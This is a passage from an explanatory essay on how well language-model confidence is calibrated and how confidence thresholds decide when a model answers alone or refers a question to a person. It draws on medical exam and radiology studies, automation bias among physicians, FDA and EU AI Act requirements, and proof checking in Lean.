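Including questions on which the models disagree would distort the temperature fit. Suppose the base model chooses A with 40% confidence and the post-trained model chooses C. The 40% is an estimate of the chance that A is right, so it is a poor guide to whether C is right. The post-trained model is usually more accurate, so copying the base model's confidence would make it underconfident. Luo, Wang and colleagues also prove that if the base model gives C less than an equal share of the probability, the best-fitting temperature for that question is infinite. When both models choose the same option, they have the same chance of being right, so the base model's confidence is a reasonable target. It may be slightly too low, because agreement is some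 evidence that the answer is right.

On MedMCQA, calibrating Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct worked almost equally well with and without labels. With a single temperature, the method, which uses no labels, reduced ECE from 21.7% to 3.9%, compared with 4.1% when the temperature was fitted with the correct answers. With vector scaling, which gives each option letter its own multiplier and offset, ECE fell to 4.1% without labels and 4.6% with them.

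The base model can come from another developer. Gemma 3 12B's base model reduced GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA from 21.2% to 7.0%, and Llama 3 8B's, which was less well calibrated itself, reduced it to 8.0%.

Results in mathematics were less consistent. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice problems, the ECE of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct fell from 30.7% to 4.1%, close to the 3.5% achieved with labels. The ECE of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, fell only from 15.2% to 7.5%, compared with 3.0% with labels.

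Luo, Wang and colleagues add that the correction improves accuracy among answers above a fixed confidence threshold. The correction lowers the scores, so fewer answers pass. Raising the threshold on the original scores would have much the same effect, so the improvement does not mean that the model has become better at recognizing its errors.

### Shen's certificate for the error rate

Suppose a clinic will let a model answer alone only if at most 20% of those answers are wrong. The clinic could test the model on 200 questions and choose a confidence threshold above which fewer than 20% of its answers were wrong. But that error rate might be low by luck, especially if the clinic tried many thresholds and kept the best.

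Shen's certificate allows for both problems. If *n* of the 200 answers are above a threshold and *k* of those are wrong, the certificate uses an upper limit *U* on the true error rate, which solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}U^i(1-U)^{n-i} = \delta$$

The left side is the chance of seeing *k* errors or fewer if the true error rate is *U*. With δ = 0.05, the true rate exceeds *U* in at most 5% of calibration samples. To allow for the choice among thresholds, Shen divides δ by the number of candidates. The procedure then picks the lowest threshold for which *U* is within the limit. If no threshold qualifies, the procedure does not let the model answer alone.

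At a 20% error limit, only three of the 22 model-task pairs received a certificate:

| Model and question set | Questions answered | Error rate on those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

On TruthfulQA, the system passed a question to a person if Qwen2.5-14B's corrected confidence was below 70.2%. The model answered a legal question about domestic violence incorrectly, with a stated confidence of 90%. Platt scaling lowered this to 69.6%, so the system passed the question to a person.

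At a 10% limit, no pair received a certificate, not even Qwen2.5-14B on ARC-Challenge, which had an 8.1% error rate. The calibration set was too small. With 20 candidate thresholds, a model that answers all 200 questions can make at most eight errors and still qualify at 10%, but a model with a true error rate of 8.1% would make about 16. Such a model would need roughly 4,000 questions to have a 90% chance of a certificate.

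A refusal therefore does not prove that a model is unsafe. Gemma 3 12B got only 10.8% of the ARC-Challenge test questions wrong but received no certificate at the 20% limit. To be certified at that limit, a model can make about 24 errors on 200 questions. Gemma would make about 22 on average, so a slightly unlucky sample could have caused the refusal.

### Why a threshold fails on other questions

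The certificate holds only if later questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. Shen tested what happens when they don't by choosing thresholds that kept errors within 20% on ARC-Challenge and applying them to TruthfulQA. Every model tested exceeded that limit. Shen then repeated the test after fitting a separate temperature for each question set.

| Model | Error rate, original scores | Questions answered | Error rate, corrected scores | Questions answered |
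|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.8% | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.3% | 99.8% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 95.9% | 49.9% | 97.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.6% | 14.4% | – | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.6% | 99.4% | 20.9% | 34.8% |

The thresholds failed because the models' confidence barely changed on the harder questions. Llama 3.1 8B got 76% of the ARC-Challenge questions right but only 51% on TruthfulQA, while its median stated confidence was at least 80% on both. The same stated confidence therefore meant a much lower chance of being right on TruthfulQA, and nearly all the answers still passed the threshold.

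Fitting a temperature on TruthfulQA calibrates the confidence scores for that dataset, which helped Gemma 3 12B. It did not help Llama 3.1 8B, whose confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.519), so no threshold could have selected a much more accurate group of answers.

How much correction a model needs also varies with the questions. The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC-Challenge, which is almost no correction, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. Adjusting the temperature for the question set alone barely helped. Across the pairs of model and question set where temperature scaling could work, mean ECE was 0.157 with one temperature for everything, 0.155 with one per question set, and 0.072 with one for each model on each set.

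In mathematics, whether a correction helps on a new problem set depends on which set it was fitted on. Ma, Schell and colleagues fitted an isotonic correction for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, where the model was 82% accurate, and applied it to GSMHard, where accuracy was 35%. ECE fell by 0.209, from 0.622 to about 0.41, because the correction lowered confidence, though not by enough. A correction fitted on GSMHard and applied to GSM8K raised ECE by 0.189, to about 0.36, more than double the uncorrected error, because it lowered confidence to suit a set on which the model usually fails. Applying a correction to a different model can increase error even more, as when one fitted to Qwen3-4B on GSM8K raised Llama's ECE on the same problems by 0.458.

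A correction fitted on one set of questions can also work on another when the questions are similar. Byun and colleagues fitted their hallucination-aware correction on each of three sets of medical image questions and tested it on the other two. Which set they used for fitting made relatively little difference. The questions in all three sets cover similar things, such as the organ, the type of scan and the abnormality.

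## Using confidence to decide when a model may answer

A hospital or company can use a confidence threshold to decide which answers a person should check. The right threshold depends on how much harm an error does compared with the extra work of having a person check the answer. If the model is overconfident, too many wrong answers will pass the threshold unchecked, and the harm they do can outweigh the work the model saves.

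### The cost of an error and the cost of a referral

Suppose a wrong answer costs *L*, a referral costs *r* and a right answer costs nothing. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, its answer costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Answering is cheaper than referring when

$$(1-p)L < r, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > 1 - \frac{r}{L}$$

If an error carries a penalty of 100 and a referral a penalty of 5, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 95%. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two penalties, so it falls to 75% if the penalty for an error is four times that for a referral. The scoring scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests has the same break-even point.

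Now suppose a model gives 600 answers with a stated confidence of 95%. If it is calibrated, 30 of them are wrong and cost 3,000. Referring all 600 would also cost 3,000, as expected at the threshold. But if only 85% of the answers are right, 90 are wrong and cost 9,000, three times what the hospital would have paid without the model.

The rule assumes that the person is always right. If the person is wrong with probability *e*, a referral really costs *r* + *eL*, and the threshold becomes

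$$p > 1 - \frac{r}{L} - e$$

If the person who receives the referral is wrong 3% of the time, the threshold in the example falls from 95% to 92%. A referral is less useful when that person makes many mistakes or tends to accept whatever the model suggested.

A single confidence threshold for all of medicine would be too strict for some questions and too lax for others, because some errors are more harmful than others. Confusing two harmless rashes does much less harm than missing a heart attack.

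### Coverage, ranking and calibration

A higher threshold reduces errors among the answers the model gives alone, but it also reduces coverage, the share of questions the model answers itself. Boie and colleagues conclude from this trade-off that no threshold is best for every use. (They write that lowering the threshold reduces confident errors, but the opposite is true.)

The invented exam from earlier illustrates the trade-off. The model gave 60 answers at 95% confidence and got 51 right. It gave another 40 at 85% confidence and got 24 right. Each error again carries a penalty of 100.

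| Policy | Errors | Total cost if a referral costs 5 | Total cost if a referral costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 25 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Answer only the 95% group | 9 | 1,100 | 1,700 |
| Refer everything | 0 | 500 | 2,000 |

When a referral costs 20, the threshold is 80% and the cheapest policy is to answer only the group with 95% stated confidence. But a program that compared stated confidence with the threshold would let the model answer both groups, because 95% and 85% are both above 80%. Recalibration lowers the two levels to 85% and 60%, so the program would refer the second group and save 800. When a referral costs 5, the threshold is 95%. Neither group reaches it after recalibration, so the model should not answer at all.

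The middle policy is possible only because the model gave its weaker answers lower confidence. If it had stated the same confidence every time, the only choices would be to answer everything or refer everything. Ranking answers well by confidence makes better policies available, and good calibration helps a program choose the right one.

Some decisions need only good ranking or only good calibration. A clinic whose staff can check a fixed number of answers a day needs good ranking, even if the scores are too high. A clinic that sets its threshold from costs also needs calibration, mainly for scores near the threshold. A manager who wants to predict how many errors will reach patients needs accurate average confidence on the answers staff don't check, even if the ranking is poor.

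In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) estimated how many answers a model must withhold when its confidence is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers, which would leave it answering only about 38 of every 100 questions. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would withhold about 28% of its right answers and answer about 57 questions. The share of right answers withheld fell below 5% only when AUROC was at least 0.95.

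These figures are a rough guide because AUROC does not fully determine the loss. Two models with the same AUROC can have different numbers of errors among their most confident answers, and those are the errors that a strict threshold lets through.

Yona and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.85 in published studies of factual questions. They conjecture that models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, not by getting better at recognizing what they don't know. The medical exam results for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 fit this view, but GPT-5.5's high AUROC on MetaMedQA suggests that newer generations can also get better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

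Yona and colleagues suggest that models give doubtful answers in cautious words instead of withholding them. A model would sound confident only if it would probably give the same answer again. This keeps more correct answers available, but it can't expose an error that the model would repeat every time. It also leaves users to decide whether to rely on an answer, so it works only if they take the wording into account.

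### Choosing between a smaller and a larger model

A smaller model that refers its doubtful answers can be a better choice than a larger model that answers everything. If a model answers a share *k* of the questions with an error rate *ε*, and costs *c* per question to run, the average cost per question is

$$k\varepsilon L + (1-k)r + c$$

As an invented example, suppose that a larger model is right 92% of the time and a smaller one 80% of the time. The smaller model's most confident 60% of answers are right 97% of the time. The larger model's most confident 80% are right 98% of the time. The two models rank their answers about equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.82. If an error costs 100, these are the average costs per question, before the cost of running the model:

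| Policy | Referral costs 5 | Referral costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Refer everything | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Larger model answers everything | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Smaller model refers 40% | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| Larger model refers 20% | 2.6 | 5.6 |

When a referral costs 5, the smaller model with deferral costs less than half as much as the larger model without it. Using the larger model without deferral is even worse than using no model, because its error rate is 8% and answering is only worthwhile below 5%. When a referral costs 20, the larger model without deferral is slightly better than the smaller one with it. The two options cost the same when a referral costs 15.5.

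The larger model with deferral is best in both cases, so the fairest comparison is with the smaller model with deferral. The larger model's advantage is 1.2 per question when referrals are cheap and 4.2 when they are expensive. The smaller model is the better choice only if it saves more than that in running costs. A doctor's time usually costs far more than a model's computation, so the larger model will often be worth paying for if it needs fewer referrals.

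The example also assumes that the smaller model ranks its answers well, which is not always true. Llama 3.1 8B's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much less well than the 70B model's. The small open models that Kapikiran and colleagues tested ranked their answers about as well as GPT-4.1, but they got so many wrong that few answers could have met a strict threshold.

### Safety and accuracy on radiology questions

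An error rate counts harmless and harmful mistakes equally. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured the two kinds separately on 200 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist marked the wrong options that could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if a doctor acted on them, and choosing one of these counted as a high-risk error.

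The researchers tested 34 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. They measured confidence by how much a model's sampled answers agreed, using an entropy-based score from 0 to 1. They classed a risky wrong answer with a score of at least 0.80 as dangerous overconfidence. Each model answered under six conditions, and the table gives the averages over all 34 models.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
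|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Text from one search of a radiology reference site | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search and reasoning system | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as the model could take | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Explanation written by a clinician | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same explanation with a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

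The two search systems show that a more accurate system can be less safe. The models were 2 points more accurate with the multi-step system than with the single search, but dangerous overconfidence rose from 5.7% to 8.0% of answers, and from 24% to 37% of all errors. A hospital that compared only accuracy would choose the system with more of the errors that a confidence threshold is likely to miss.

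The clinician's explanation produced by far the best results. But the clinician knew the right answer when writing it, so these figures are an upper limit on what better information could achieve, not an estimate of what a hospital could expect.

Wind and colleagues conclude that safety depends more on how a hospital deploys a model than on the model's scale. In their analysis, the six conditions accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors and model family for 8%. These figures don't show that size matters little, because the analysis had no separate term for size. Differences between large and small models of one family are part of the 43% it left unexplained. Two of the six conditions also gave the models an explanation that pointed to the right answer, which made the conditions look more important. Wind and colleagues call their comparison of sizes descriptive, because the models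 differ in much more than size.

The results also suggest that agreement between answers would be a weak basis for deciding when to defer here. When models received only the question, average confidence was 94.9% on right answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. With the multi-step system, the figures were 96.8% and 93.0%. More accurate models also tended to be more confident when wrong. Across all models and conditions, confidence on wrong answers rose by 0.4 points for each additional point of accuracy. A threshold chosen for a weaker model may therefore miss a larger share of a stronger model's errors.

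Comparing several models does not solve this problem. Three Qwen3 models with 4B, 14B and 32B parameters all chose the same wrong option on 7.5% of the questions with no other information. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1 did so on 9% of the questions after a single search. The majority vote of these three was wrong on 13% of the questions, so a rule that referred questions only when the models disagreed would have missed more than two-thirds of those errors.

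When models received only the question, 15 of the 200 questions accounted for about 46% of all high-risk errors. All 34 models got the worst of these questions wrong.

### How people respond to confident answers

Deferral and cautious wording both depend on people noticing errors. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 301 people read a model's explanations and judged how likely its answers were to be correct. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. With the models' ordinary explanations, people's judgments had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which the participants couldn't see, had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions.

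Longer explanations made people trust an answer more but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People were also less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am somewhat sure". When the researchers selected cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's judgments were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

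But people's own answers did not become more accurate. Most of them had no special knowledge of the subjects, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People can use accurate confidence estimates to spot a doubtful answer, but they need knowledge or another source to find a better one. A hospital therefore gains little by referring questions to someone who knows less than the model.

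Boie and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Kim and colleagues found that expressed uncertainty reduced people's overreliance on a model's answers.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment did not involve a language model, and the researchers chose the error rate, so the size of the effect may differ in practice.

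Training in AI does not remove this problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in which physicians could choose whether to consult a model. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 physicians, who had completed a 20-hour course in AI, worked through six invented cases. Some received error-free suggestions from GPT-4o, and others received suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of participants consulted the model, and the group with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

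A real model gives both good and bad advice, so finding out whether it helps doctors requires comparing their diagnoses with and without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) did this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, with 13 family doctors and 260 simulated consultations. A diagnostic assistant based on GPT-4o listened to each conversation, and the doctor could see its suggestions in a random selection of cases. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, which included the correct one in 74.6% of cases when they could see the suggestions and 62.3% when they could not.

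The assistant also ran in the background when doctors could not see it, so the researchers could measure how often doctors made the same mistakes on their own and avoid counting that agreement as overreliance. Doctors' first diagnosis matched the assistant's wrong suggestions 55.8% of the time when they could see them and 38.8% when they could not. This suggests that doctors copied some errors, but the difference could be due to chance (P=.09).

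The benefit to accuracy calls for some caution because Cusacovich and colleagues chose difficult cases and did not let doctors in either group use other diagnostic aids. One of the three authors also works for the company that makes the assistant.

Earlier trials found very different benefits from giving physicians a language model. In a 2024 trial that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarizes, 50 physicians had a median reasoning score of 76% with a model and 74% without one. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it, so the physicians who used it missed much of the possible benefit. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) reports a later trial in Pakistan with 58 physicians, who averaged 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without. The model alone did better overall than the physicians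 who used it, but those physicians did better in about a third of cases. Better confidence information could help physicians decide when to overrule a model.

A trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences is designed to test whether showing physicians a model's accuracy and confidence reduces their overreliance on it. Physicians see the model's usual accuracy and a color-coded confidence signal for each case, according to DecenTrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which lists the trial as recruiting 50 participants as of March 2026. Even if the signal reduces overreliance, its value in practice will depend on how well it separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

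### From exam questions to clinical work

Doctors usually begin with incomplete information and a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, whereas most exam questions give the relevant facts and ask for one answer. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. They revealed each case in stages, from the differential diagnosis through testing to the final diagnosis and treatment.

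The models did best on the final diagnosis. Mass General Brigham, the hospital system that led the study, says they all got it right more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information. But they often failed more than 80% of the questions about differential diagnosis.

The second figure sounds worse than it is, because a question counted as a failure unless the model included every correct option and no incorrect one. If a model judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will fail 80% of such questions. A regression in the study gives a more moderate estimate, with accuracy 21 points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis.

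Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single answer and are not ready to advise patients without supervision. The failure rate alone does not support the first claim, because a model could also fail by listing too many conditions. The researchers didn't measure confidence or compare the models with doctors. They also left optional reasoning settings off, which probably lowered the scores of some of the newer models. Still, their results show that good performance on final diagnoses does not fully carry over to the earlier stages, when a doctor is most uncertain and might want a model's help.

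*Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* found a similar difference on a prenatal diagnosis exam. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks on matching questions, which mainly test recall. On questions about patient cases, even the best model scored up to 25 points below the chief physician.

Unfamiliar patients are a particular problem for a confidence threshold. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive that models gave such patients the same numerical confidence as textbook cases. A threshold set on textbook cases would then accept answers about both. Shen measured the same failure when applying thresholds from one question set to another.

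A model can also ask for missing information before it answers or refers the case. Lange and colleagues developed a framework, BODHI, that encourages this. It raised one model's rate of asking appropriate clarifying questions from less than 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%. The researchers have tested it only on written cases, so it is unclear how well it would work with real patients. Any estimate of the work that deferral creates would also have to include the time doctors spend answering these questions.

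### What regulators require

Current rules in the United States and the European Union emphasize human oversight more than calibration. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software for health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device. Issued on January 29, it replaced a version from January 6, which had replaced guidance from 2022 (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). The guidance is not binding, but it interprets conditions set by law.

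To be exempt, software must not analyze medical images or certain signals, such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, support a health professional's decisions, and let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation rather than rely mainly on the software. A model that answers without anyone checking does not meet the last condition. Software that advises patients directly is also a device.

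The FDA notes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, increases when people have little time. Software for urgent decisions therefore does not qualify for the exemption. For other software, the agency recommends that developers describe the data and method behind the software's recommendations, the results of validation studies, and any missing or unexpected information about the patient. The agency does not mention calibration or ask for a confidence score in this guidance to developers.

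One example in the FDA's guidance depends on good calibration. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that gives a health professional a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", provided it meets the other conditions. An overconfident model will rate alternatives as improbable too often, and the guidance doesn't specify how a developer should show that the alternatives are improbable.

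The guidance does not require calibration, but it also does not cover what the FDA requires of software that is a device. The agency may therefore still consider calibration when it reviews a system that answers alone.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and developers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which measures they used. Neither article specifically requires them to report calibration, so a developer could state that a model is 90% accurate without saying how confident it is in the 10% of answers it gets wrong. These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December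 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*.

A hospital can ask for more than these rules require. To set a threshold, it needs the model's error rate and coverage at several confidence levels, measured on cases like its own and preferably for each specialty. An overall expected calibration error (ECE) would not be enough to choose the threshold.

### Checking proofs in mathematics

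In mathematics, software can sometimes catch a confident error before anyone relies on it. If a model writes a proof in Lean, Lean's proof checker rejects the proof unless every step follows, however confident the model is.

This changes the cost calculation. A failed proof costs only the computation that went into it. If a proof is worth *V*, an attempt costs *a* and the model has a chance *μ* of success, an attempt is worthwhile when

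$$\mu V > a, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mu > \frac{a}{V}$$

With a value of 100 and a cost of 5, the model should try a mathematical problem whenever its chance of success is above 5%. In the medical example with the same numbers, it should answer only when that chance is above 95%. Overconfidence still leads people to waste computation on mathematical problems the model can't solve, such as most of the open conjectures that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempted.

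A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement. If someone translated the original question into that statement incorrectly, the checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. A person still has to compare the statement with the question, but this is usually much less work than checking a long proof. A proof checker cannot help when a model gives only a final number or an informal argument, so a student who asks for help with a competition problem may have no more protection from a confident error than a patient does.

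Software can check some medical answers too. The FDA's examples of exempt software include programs that compare a patient's drugs with approved labeling and warn of dangerous interactions. A hospital could use such a program to catch a model's confident error about a prescription. But no program can confirm most diagnoses from the patient's record alone. Doctors need further tests, another opinion or time to see how the illness develops, and a confident wrong answer can persuade them not to look further.
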